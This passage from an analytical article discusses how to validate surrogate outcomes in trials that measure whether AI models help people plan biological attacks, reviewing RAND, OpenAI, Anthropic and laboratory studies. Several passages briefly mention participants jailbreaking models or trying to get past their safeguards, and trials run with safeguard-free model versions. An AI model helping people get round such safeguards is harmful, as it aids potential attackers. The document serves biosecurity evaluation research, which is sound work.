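**P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)**

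Among people with the same surrogate result, the chance of the target outcome must be the same in both arms. In the invented trial, attackers with good plans must succeed as often with AI as without it, and the same must hold for attackers with poor plans. Only the row with unchanged success rates meets this independence condition.

Prentice wrote the condition for events that occur over time. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, restate it for a yes-or-no outcome and show in a few lines why it works. The rate of the target outcome in each arm is an average over the possible surrogate results:

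P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

Under the independence condition, Z drops out of the first factor. If the treatment also leaves the surrogate unchanged, Z drops out of the second factor as well, so the two arms must have the same rate. A treatment that changes the target outcome must therefore change the surrogate too.

The reverse inference, from an effect on the surrogate to an effect on the target, requires two further conditions. The surrogate must predict the target, so that P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The changes in the surrogate must also not cancel out, as they would if AI improved some plans and spoiled others, leaving the average chance of success unchanged.

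Prentice's breast cancer example shows how demanding this is. Researchers wanted to judge screening by the number of advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that cancers outside it almost never kill, or screening could prevent deaths that the surrogate misses. It must also be strict enough that screened and unscreened women with advanced cancer face the same risk of death. Each requirement makes the other harder to meet. Graders who set a pass mark for attack plans have a similar problem. Plans that pass a low mark vary widely in quality, and AI may change the mix. If graders raise the mark, AI may improve many dangerous plans that still fail.

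A surrogate is also valid only for the treatments being compared. According to Prentice, blood pressure may be a suitable surrogate for heart disease in trials of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in trials of cholesterol drugs. By the same reasoning, plan quality may predict success among people who use search engines but not among people who use AI.

Testing the condition requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the target outcome for the same people. Prentice added that investigators would usually also need an argument about mechanism, and he was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of surrogate outcomes. He cited a large prevention trial that improved blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

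### The proportion of the effect explained

A surrogate passes Prentice's test when the analyst finds no remaining difference between the arms, and a trial that is too small will usually find none. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest estimating how much of the treatment effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the surrogate ÷ effect before adjusting)

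Freedman and colleagues measure the proportion of a treatment's effect that a surrogate explains, which would be 1 for a perfect surrogate. They tried the measure on a trial in which 3,806 men with high cholesterol took the drug cholestyramine or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. Heart attacks and deaths from heart disease were less common with the drug (6.9% compared with 8.8%). On the logarithmic scale of the analysis, the drug's effect was −0.261, and it shrank to −0.131 after adjustment for each man's cholesterol a year into the trial. Cholesterol thus explained about 50% of the benefit, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 591%, which Freedman and colleagues call "too wide to convey any useful information".

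The estimate was so imprecise because the drug's effect was only about twice its standard error. At that size, according to their calculations, a trial has at most a 39% chance of showing that even a perfect surrogate explains at least half of the effect. When the effect is four times its standard error, the chance rises to as much as 92%. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the cholestyramine trial would have needed about 13,000 men to reach that ratio. Even then, the chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains at least three quarters of the effect would be only about 25%.

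The "proportion" can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. In the invented trial, the extra good plans would raise success by 3.6 percentage points if the old success rates held. When AI also helps with execution, the total gain is 10.4 points, so plan quality explains 35% of it. When good plans hide poor understanding, the total effect is −0.6 points, and the proportion is −600%. Molenberghs and colleagues warn that the measure is unstable when the overall effect is close to zero, and problematic when the surrogate's relation to the target differs between the arms, as it does here. At best, the measure requires one very large trial that records both outcomes.

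### Comparing effects across trials

A single trial supplies only one effect on the surrogate and one on the target, which is too little to show whether one predicts the other. In 2000 Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and others proposed a method that uses many trials. For each trial, the analyst estimates the treatment's effect on the surrogate (α) and on the target outcome (β). In its simplest version, the trial-level R² is the squared correlation between the two across trials:

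R²(trial) = cov(α, β)² ÷ [var(α) × var(β)]

A trial-level R² of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate exactly determines the effect on the target, and 0 means that it does not help predict that effect linearly. Analysts report this separately from the individual-level R², which describes how closely the two outcomes are associated within the same patient. Trials in which the treatment had no effect are still useful for estimating the trial-level R², whereas the usual version of Prentice's criteria requires a significant effect on both outcomes.

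Suppose the three AI rows of the table came from trials of three different models. Each model raised the share of good plans by 40 points, but the effects on success were +3.6, −0.6 and +10.4 points. The effect on the surrogate was the same in all three trials, so it can't explain why the effects on success differed, even though people with good plans succeeded more often in every trial.

The method needs a lot of data. Molenberghs and colleagues apply it to five trials of the schizophrenia drug risperidone, with a 30-item symptom scale as the surrogate and the doctor's overall impression of change as the target. Five trials were too few to fit the full statistical model. They also tried treating each of the 176 investigators as a separate trial, but some of these had only two patients. For simplified yes-or-no versions of the two scales, the trial-level R² was about 0.5, with a 95% confidence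 interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so the surrogate could be nearly useless or fairly good.

An investigator needs more than a precise R² to draw a conclusion from a new trial. The surrogate threshold effect, which Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse introduced in 2006, is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets an investigator confidently predict some effect on the target. To find it, the analyst fits a line through the results of past trials, draws a prediction interval around it and finds where the interval's lower limit crosses zero.

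Suppose past trials of attack planning had shown 0.09 extra points of success for every extra point of good plans, as in the row with unchanged success rates. If individual trials scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the threshold is 1.96 × 1.5 ÷ 0.09, or about 33 points, and AI's 40-point effect on plans would exceed it. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the threshold is about 65 points, and the same effect would be too small to predict any rise in harm.

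For safety, the upper limit of the interval is at least as important. With the smaller scatter, a trial in which AI made no difference to plans would still be compatible with a rise of 2.9 points in successful attacks, doubling the original 2.8%. Larger trials would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from real differences between treatments. Estimating the threshold requires the same collection of past trials as estimating R², with the target outcome measured in all of them.

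### Two potential results for each person

Many attackers who write good plans with AI would have written poor ones without it, so comparing them with good planners in the control arm compares different kinds of people. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin addressed this in 2002 with principal stratification. *Informed decision‐making* explains that each participant has two potential results, one under each treatment, and that a trial reveals only one. Principal stratification groups people by both of their potential surrogate results.

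If AI never turns a good plan into a poor one, 20% of participants in the invented trial would write a good plan with or without AI, 40% would do so only with AI, and 40% would write a poor plan either way. Frangakis and Rubin require "causal necessity", meaning that the treatment may affect the target outcome only in people whose surrogate it affects. Plan quality therefore passes only if AI makes no difference to the success of the 60% whose plans would be equally good or equally poor without it.

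The row in which good plans hide poor understanding violates this requirement. Without AI, people who would write good plans either way succeed 10% of the time. In the AI arm, good plans succeed 3% of the time on average, and two thirds of them were written by people who needed AI's help to write a good plan. Even if all of those plans failed, the remaining third would succeed only 9% of the time, so AI must have lowered the chances of success for some people who did not need its help with the plan.

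This conclusion relied on knowing the success rates and on assuming that AI never spoils a plan. In practice, an analyst needs a trial that records both the surrogate and the target, and must then use baseline measurements or further assumptions to guess what each person's results would have been in the other arm. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that even infinitely many randomised trials could not reveal how individual effects on the surrogate correlate with those on the target. The trial-level method has the advantage of using average effects, which are easier to estimate. Uplift trials could get closer to the individual effects by having each participant write one plan with AI and one without, although practice on the first plan would influence the second.

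### The surrogate index

All of these methods need trials that measure the target outcome. Economists often have none, because a job-training programme may take decades to show its full effect on earnings. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine two datasets instead. The first comes from an experiment and records the treatment and several short-term surrogates. The second is observational and records the same surrogates and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment. The analyst uses the second dataset to build a surrogate index, which is the long-term outcome predicted from the surrogates, then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares its average in the two arms.

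Athey and colleagues checked the method on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results from four sites. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and the treatment assignments from the other three sites, then tried to estimate the program's long-term effect in Riverside. With six quarters of data, they came close to the actual effect, and the standard error for the effect on employment was 35% smaller than with the actual long-term results.

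Apart from proper assignment to treatment, the method makes two assumptions. Prentice's independence condition must hold in the experiment, and the surrogates must predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. When no dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome, researchers cannot use the data to test these assumptions. Athey and colleagues could test theirs only because they had the results they had set aside.

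Suppose we had a complete pre-AI archive of attackers, with their plans graded and their successes recorded, and that good plans succeeded 10% of the time and poor plans 1%. Applied to the invented trial, the index would predict success rates of 2.8% and 6.4%, a risk ratio of 2.3. The prediction would be the same whether the true ratio was 2.3, 0.8 or 4.7.

Several surrogates are usually safer than one. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but a misleading advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring how long people spend on the website helps to distinguish the two cases. They also describe a skill that researchers can observe only through a written exam and an oral exam, both imperfect. An attack plan resembles the written exam. If investigators also questioned participants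 about their plans, without AI to help them answer, they might detect poor understanding.

### The surrogate paradox

AI can improve a surrogate that is correlated with success, such as the quality of attackers' plans, and still cause fewer attackers to succeed. This can happen if good plans hide poor understanding. Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the example of CAST, a trial in which drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths. In an uplift trial, the paradox would be good for the public, because it would mean that AI makes attackers less effective.

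Chen, Geng and Jia showed that a surrogate can satisfy Prentice's criterion, or the principal stratification criterion, and still produce the paradox. In *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, VanderWeele (2013) examined how the paradox arises. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises his conditions for avoiding it as three questions about a proposed surrogate.

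Two of the questions cover failures familiar from medicine. The treatment may do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as AI would if it weakened attackers' understanding, or something else may produce the correlation between surrogate and target, as in Xu and colleagues' example. The remaining question is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the target.

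A surrogate can fail in this last way even if it meets Prentice's condition. Suppose plans receive 0, 5 or 10 points, and attackers succeed 10% of the time with 5 or 10 points but never with 0. Without AI, everyone scores 5. AI raises 60% of the plans to 10, which doesn't make them more likely to succeed, and misleads the other 40% of attackers into writing plans worth 0. The average score rises from 5 to 6, while the success rate falls from 10% to 6%. The score still meets Prentice's condition because, at any given score, success is equally likely with and without AI.

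If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", an investigator can be more confident about the direction of the effect, but those answers are judgements. The formula for averaging over surrogate results gives stricter conditions. AI cannot reduce the success rate if three things are true: at every score, people with AI succeed at least as often as people without it; the success rate without AI never falls as the score rises; and AI increases the share of people above every possible score. Uplift trials can check only the last condition, and they need to report the whole distribution of scores to do so, because the 40% of plans that AI ruined would not show up in an average.

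Ruling out the paradox establishes the direction of an effect but not its size. When AI also helps with execution, a prediction from the surrogate that assumes unchanged success rates gets the direction right but gives a risk ratio of 2.3 instead of 4.7. Xu and colleagues show that a surrogate can also misrank who benefits most. In one of their examples, a treatment benefits everyone on both the surrogate and the outcome, but the people who gain most on the surrogate gain least on the outcome. A planner who could treat only half of them and relied on the surrogate would choose the half who benefit least. An AI developer who used a surrogate to decide which users to restrict first could make the same mistake.

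### Testing the links before the last one

None of these tests can be run on the last link, from the final surrogate to the harm, when the harm is an attack that may never be observed. Prentice's condition, the proportion explained and principal stratification require the target outcome to be measured in the trial itself. The trial-level R² and the surrogate threshold effect require it to be measured in many earlier trials. The surrogate index needs it only in separate data, but assumes the independence condition instead of testing it.

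Researchers can test an earlier surrogate against a later one by treating the later one as the target outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, have considered a blood marker as a surrogate for tumour shrinkage, which is itself a surrogate for survival. In a biology trial, the same participants could answer written questions, carry out separate laboratory steps and then attempt the full workflow with harmless material. The investigators would check whether, among participants with equal written scores, those with AI completed the laboratory steps as often as those without it. They could then run the same check between the laboratory steps and the full workflow. If AI raised written scores, but participants with AI completed fewer laboratory steps than those with the same scores and no AI, the written test would be a poor guide to laboratory uplift and a doubtful guide to any later outcome.

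These checks require far larger trials than the surrogate result does. If AI raises the share of people who write good plans from 20% to 60%, a trial with about 20 people per arm has an 80% chance of detecting the increase. To have the same chance of detecting that good plans lead to a finished workflow less often with AI, say 3% of the time instead of 10%, a trial needs about 800 people per arm, because few people finish and only a fifth of the control group write a good plan. In Hong and colleagues' virus trial, only nine participants completed the central sequence of tasks.

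A chain of tested links can also predict less well than the individual links suggest. Suppose that, across many trials, effects on written answers predict effects on laboratory steps with an R² of 0.5, effects on laboratory steps predict effects on the finished workflow equally well, and both correlations are positive. The R² between effects on written answers and effects on the finished workflow could then be anything from 0 to 1. It would be 0.25 if the prediction errors on the two links were unrelated. If each link had an R² of 0.8, the R² for the whole chain would be at least 0.36. Investigators can avoid this uncertainty by measuring both written answers and the finished workflow in the same trials and comparing the effects directly. They must still rely on judgement about how well the finished workflow predicts an attack.

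## Trials that score written plans, protocols and answers

The surrogates furthest from a biological attack are written work. Participants produce an attack plan, a laboratory protocol or answers to test questions, which are scored by experts or against an answer key. Because nobody handles biological material, these trials are cheaper and safer than trials of practical work, but they leave more of the attack untested.

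### Attack plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early trial at RAND that used language models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, in four scenarios. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models. The organisers suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models well. Each team had seven weeks to write an operational plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

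Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues then combined the biological and operational scores into a single measure:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This geometric mean penalises a plan that is very weak in one respect. One team with AI scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gives a viability of 2.37. An ordinary average would have given 2.88.

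Plans written with AI averaged 3.30 for viability, and plans written without it averaged 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The 95% confidence interval calculated from the 12 scores runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so AI could have made the plans considerably worse or noticeably better. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the models could not help with planning a biological attack. The comparison between the arms is too imprecise to support that conclusion, but they had other evidence for it, since no team, with or without AI, wrote a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

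The differences between teams were much larger than any effect of AI. Two additional teams with AI but little knowledge of biology or language models scored 1.25 and 2.12. A third additional team, skilled at jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules), had the highest score, 5.24, but its chat logs showed that its success in biology came mainly from reading academic papers carefully.

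OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial, which tested individuals instead of teams. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each participant completed five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. The tasks concerned different biological agents so that no participant could combine the answers into a weapon, but this also meant that nobody wrote a complete plan.

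On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although a gain in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else.

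It is unclear why the experts gained more. They may have asked better questions, but they also used a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the public version and spent some time trying to get around its safeguards. By one count, the model refused a request in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'.

OpenAI found a possible mild uplift and RAND found none, but the two results may not differ much. Although the scales are not identical, RAND's confidence interval easily includes a gain as large as that of OpenAI's students and nearly reaches that of its experts. OpenAI suggests that the sample size, the scoring and the version of GPT-4 might explain the difference.

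### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes its trial results in system cards, documents that describe how a company tested a new model. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises one of these trials. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. The institute lists no human uplift trials for the six other developers it compared.

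Anthropic concluded in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 that this and other tests could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training, and it released the model with stricter safeguards. Trials this small can reliably detect only very large effects. With ten people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, where the average plan written with AI is better than about 90% of those written without it.

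Anthropic later set a harder task for more qualified people. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, it asked experts with doctoral-level training to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Those with the model averaged 0.668 out of 1, about 1.97 times the control group's score, which implies a control score of about 0.34. In previous trials, experts had scored 0.498 with Claude Opus 4 and 0.403 with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic cautions that the time allowed and other conditions changed between trials, so the newer model may not account for the whole improvement.

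Anthropic had decided in advance to treat either of two results as an important warning: a score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors per protocol out of a possible 18. The score came very close to the first threshold, while the average number of errors was 5.8. A ratio is an awkward measure for a score that cannot exceed 1, because the largest possible ratio depends on the control group's score. If the control group had averaged more than 0.5, even perfect protocols from everyone with AI would not have doubled its score.

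In Anthropic's 2026 trials of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, experts with the model scored 0.64 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a ratio of about 1.7. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the model's system card, reports an average of 4.3 critical errors in the virology trial, in which nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial, participants planned a catastrophic biological attack, and graders judged none of the plans both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

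If the list of errors had not changed, an average of 4.3 would have been low enough to trigger the warning Anthropic set for Opus 4.5. However, experts using Claude Opus 4.6, which came between the two models, made 6.6 critical errors on average, more than those who used the older Opus 4.5. A change of participants or conditions can evidently matter as much as a new model generation, so Anthropic can learn more from comparing the two arms of one trial than from comparing successive trials.

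Because trials with people take a long time, participants in Anthropic's Opus 4.5 trial used an earlier version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic inferred from the two versions' similar performance on automated tests that the released version was equally capable. Any conclusion about how much the released version would help an attacker therefore relies on two surrogates, the automated tests in place of a trial and the trial in place of an attack.

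### How graders turn a plan into a number

RAND's experts gave each plan an overall rating, but most later investigators used a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. Biosecurity specialists at the company Gryphon Scientific wrote OpenAI's rubric from model answers to each task. The accuracy score measured whether a participant included the key steps. A participant who missed a basic step received no points for the advanced steps that depended on it, because the work would have failed at that point in a laboratory. The completeness score covered the details needed to carry out the steps. One expert marked the answers without knowing who had used AI, a second confirmed the marks, and a language model checked them again.

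A rubric makes marking more consistent, but someone still has to decide what the marks mean. In principle, only 10 out of 10 for accuracy meant that a participant had described a successful procedure. OpenAI chose 8 as its level of concern and admitted that it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous. Some of the gain in completeness may also reflect longer answers rather than better information. People who search the web do not always write down every useful detail they find, whereas a language model tends to write everything out.

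Critical errors are closer to what matters in an attack. Anthropic notes that a single one would probably make a protocol fail, so the most useful figure would be the share of protocols that contain none. The average number of errors can give a misleading impression of that share. Experts using Claude Opus 4 made 8.36 critical errors on average. If all 18 possible errors were equally likely and independent, about one protocol in 76,000 would contain none at that average. The share would be about one in 1,100 at the average for Opus 4.5 and about one in 140 at the average for Mythos Preview.

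| Model | Average critical errors | Protocols with no errors, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.36 | 1 in 76,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 1 in 140 |

Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the average score rose by a third, but if errors were independent, the chance of a protocol without critical errors would have risen about seventyfold. Real errors are not independent because some experts are much better than others, so the true share of protocols without critical errors is probably higher than these figures at every stage. Two trials with the same average could therefore imply quite different levels of danger if a few people made no errors in one and everyone made a few in the other.

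Experts also have to agree on the scores. RAND's experts first scored the plans separately, then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained it, then the one who had given the highest did the same, and after a discussion everyone submitted a final score. This process lowered scores by more than half a point on average, more than twice the measured difference between plans written with and without AI.

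The discussion may well have improved the scores by exposing flaws that some experts had missed. But agreement after discussion shows only that the experts share a view. Nobody can carry out the plans to see which succeed, so the experts never learn whether their past scores were right.

### What a plan's score leaves out

RAND and OpenAI acknowledge that they tested planning and access to information, not the physical work. A plan's score also doesn't measure whether its author would persist for months or notice that something had gone wrong.

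Some of the omissions can make AI look less dangerous than it is. An error that the rubric treats as fatal may delay an attacker by only a few weeks if a failed experiment reveals it and a second attempt corrects it. An AI system might also help find the error. Conversely, a protocol with no listed errors can fail because of a difficulty that the rubric's writers did not foresee.

How much this matters depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions convey poorly. Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally considered it important, but some thought others exaggerate it as a barrier. The company says it does not know how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. It also acknowledges that success in writing a protocol may correlate poorly with success in carrying it out.

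### Eight sets of biology tasks

The largest reported gains come from test questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities or social sciences, answered questions from six of the sets over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on the two sets that involved coding, and most of them completed a single task in one of the two arms. Participants in the AI arm could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

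Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer instead of the probability, and they label its confidence interval as an odds ratio in their results. Their adjusted accuracies, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, give a lower but still large risk ratio of about 3.4.

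| Task set | What it asks for | Time limit | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in virology experiments | 1.5 hours | 27.7% with AI, 5.1% without; experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge of work with human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 41.3% with AI, 10.4% without; experts 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic laboratory techniques | 1.5 hours | 25.3% with AI; experts 32.5%, models alone 49.2% |
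| LAB-Bench | Reading papers, figures, protocols and DNA sequences | 1.5 hours | 42.2% with AI; models alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult academic questions | 4 hours | 27.8% with AI; best model alone 21.1% |
| World Class Biology | Research questions in up to five parts | 6 hours | Higher scores with AI |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Three coding tasks | 5 hours | 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without on one task; nobody scored on another |
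| Long-Form Virology | A virology design problem in six parts | 13 hours | 53.4% with AI, 58.2% without; not a significant difference |

The last of these results suggests how AI helped. Zhang and colleagues gave participants in both arms of the Long-Form Virology task the published paper that described the central method. They think this removed much of AI's advantage, because participants had to read the information rather than search for it. If they are right, AI was helping novices find the relevant knowledge more than apply it. The instructions for the human participants also accidentally left out a section worth three of the ten marking criteria in the task's final part.

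Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and they had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had up to an hour and a half on these sets. More time might have raised the experts' scores, but it cannot explain why the novices with AI did so well, because novices without AI had just as long and did far worse.

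Only ten people produced the results for the six question sets. Some participants in the study had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so although they were beginners in biology, they may have been unusually good at using AI. The study therefore provides good evidence about many kinds of question but much weaker evidence about the range of people who might misuse a model.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

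Companies and researchers often cite the Virology Capabilities Test because it concerns practical problems rather than textbook facts. SecureBio developed it with other researchers to test whether a model or a person can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. Questions combine text with images and present several statements. In the version that Anthropic and Zhang and colleagues used, an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

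This strict marking explains why experts score only about 22%. It also makes small differences near the bottom of the scale hard to interpret. Random guessing would get one question in 16 right if each had four statements, or one in 32 if each had five. The novices without AI scored 5.1%, so they may have known almost nothing. The AI arm scored 5.4 times as high, but a ratio with such a small denominator can change a great deal with a few lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues also scored answers by how many statements a participant would need to add or remove to make them correct. The AI arm did better on this measure too, so its advantage did not depend on the strict marking.

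AI models' scores on the test have risen quickly, from 42.9% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result in which the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions chosen to match each expert's speciality.

The test covers one kind of help an experienced colleague provides, advice about a failed experiment. But each question's writer has already noticed the problem, selected a useful image and listed the possible explanations. A beginner at the bench may not realise that anything is wrong, or may describe it so badly that even an excellent adviser gives the wrong answer. A model that scores 57% when experts score 22% probably has more of the virology knowledge that this format tests, but the test does not measure how much of it a beginner could use.

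### From paper to practice

A novice who submits an excellent answer may not understand it. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often outscored novices using them, and that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. About 80% of participants with AI asked it directly for answers to key questions. On such tasks, the person can add little to the model's answer and may even make it worse. The score then measures the quality of the model's answers and the user's willingness to copy them, rather than the skill needed in a laboratory.

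The study by Zhang and colleagues provides little support for their suggestion that AI may be making tacit knowledge less of a barrier, because no participant did any practical work. They describe the effect in a physical laboratory as an open question. Hong and colleagues, whose novices used models from the same period, found no significant gain in completing the central laboratory tasks.

Poor understanding would matter less if an attacker could keep asking the model for help. People often follow instructions successfully without knowing why they work, and someone with an AI assistant doesn't need to remember the whole plan. A trial that removed the AI after the planning stage could underestimate the danger. Poor understanding matters most for steps that the user cannot easily describe or photograph, because the model cannot correct a mistake without information about it.

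Users are also poor judges of whether a model has helped them. One RAND team reported that it had got the information it needed from the model, then received the lowest score of the 12 main teams. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants were overconfident both with and without AI. Those who said they were 100% sure were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. Someone who acted on a confident wrong answer could waste months or have an accident, whereas in an exam they would only lose a mark.

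Refusals can also make a capable model look harmless. One of RAND's two models refused so many detailed questions that the teams went back to searching the web. In the Long-Form Virology tests of models working alone, two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and Zhang and colleagues scored each refusal as zero. A low average in these cases does not show that the models lacked the knowledge.

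Whether to remove the model's safeguards depends on what the trial is meant to estimate. A trial without them estimates what the model could contribute if someone stole it or found a reliable jailbreak, while a trial of the public version estimates how much help ordinary users can get. The second estimate is out of date as soon as someone publishes a better way around the safeguards. OpenAI's trial gave the two versions to groups with different expertise, so it could not separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of expertise. It could have done so by randomly assigning the versions within each group.

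Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse, because 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty overcoming them. Language models produced this figure by searching participants' written comments for complaints, and someone who had trouble may not have mentioned it. The coding also looks unreliable, because the models marked 22% of participants in the control condition as having encountered an AI refusal, although that group was not allowed to use AI. The test scores are better evidence that the safeguards did not stop people from getting useful answers, but many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory work, so there was no reason for a model to refuse them.

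### Why a sound plan still matters

Defenders of written trials can reply that many attacks are impossible without a sound plan. The share of people who could carry out such an attack cannot exceed the share who could obtain a plan. If only 1% of people with AI could write a workable protocol, at most 1% could succeed, however skilled they were in the laboratory. A high score does not set a minimum success rate, since everyone might write an excellent protocol and then fail at the first practical step.

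Consistently poor plans are therefore more informative than good ones, and several trials found poor performance. RAND's experts found no satisfactory plan, few of OpenAI's participants scored 9 or 10 on any task except the first, and nobody in the Mythos Preview virology trial wrote a complete protocol. These results are reassuring about typical participants, but such small trials provide less evidence about exceptional ones, who may be the most dangerous. If none of ten people with AI writes a workable plan, the true share who could might still be as high as 26%. With 30 people, it might still be nearly 10%.

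The argument also depends on the graders being right about which plans would fail, and on attackers being unable to repair a bad plan as they go. A plan also doesn't have to come from AI. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how easily they could find dangerous protocols and troubleshooting advice online. Yet biological attacks are rare. Mouton and colleagues cite a database that records 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. OpenAI infers that the obstacles are more likely to be access to a laboratory and practical expertise. If so, a better plan would remove an obstacle that many potential attackers could already overcome, and the number of attacks might hardly change.

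In two long virology tasks that models complete alone, Anthropic treats a score below 50% as grounds for ruling out a dangerous level of ability, and a score above 80% as a sign that the model may have reached it. With five attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84.5% and 91.2%. A developer can no longer argue that a model with such scores is harmless because it cannot write the protocol, so any remaining reassurance has to come from evidence that people would fail to carry the protocol out.

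## Trials that score work done in a laboratory

Even if a model can write a good protocol, a beginner may be unable to carry it out. Several groups have tested this by putting novices in a laboratory and checking what they produce. These laboratory trials found much smaller effects than trials that score written work, although only one of the laboratory trials with published numbers is large.

### The Active Site trial

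Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the virus trial that Hong and colleagues describe. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI before being randomly assigned to an arm. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The 77 people in the AI arm could use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and later GPT-5. These versions had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The 76 people in the internet arm could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but firewalls blocked AI tools. Nobody in either arm could ask another person for help.

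The trial had five tasks. Participants began by learning to measure tiny volumes of liquid (micropipetting). The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. In the last task, participants measured a quantity of RNA. The investigators provided the equipment and the goal of each task, but participants had to find a protocol themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

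Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people scoring their work did not. Everyone submitted samples under a code, and two couriers mixed the samples from both arms before passing them on. Most of the scores came from instruments, which measured, for example, how many cells were alive. This avoids a problem with written plans, where a grader may reward fluent prose.

Hong and colleagues registered their primary outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body for AI companies. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Registration and blinding also limit how much a funder's interests could have affected the result.

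| Outcome | AI arm | Internet arm | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

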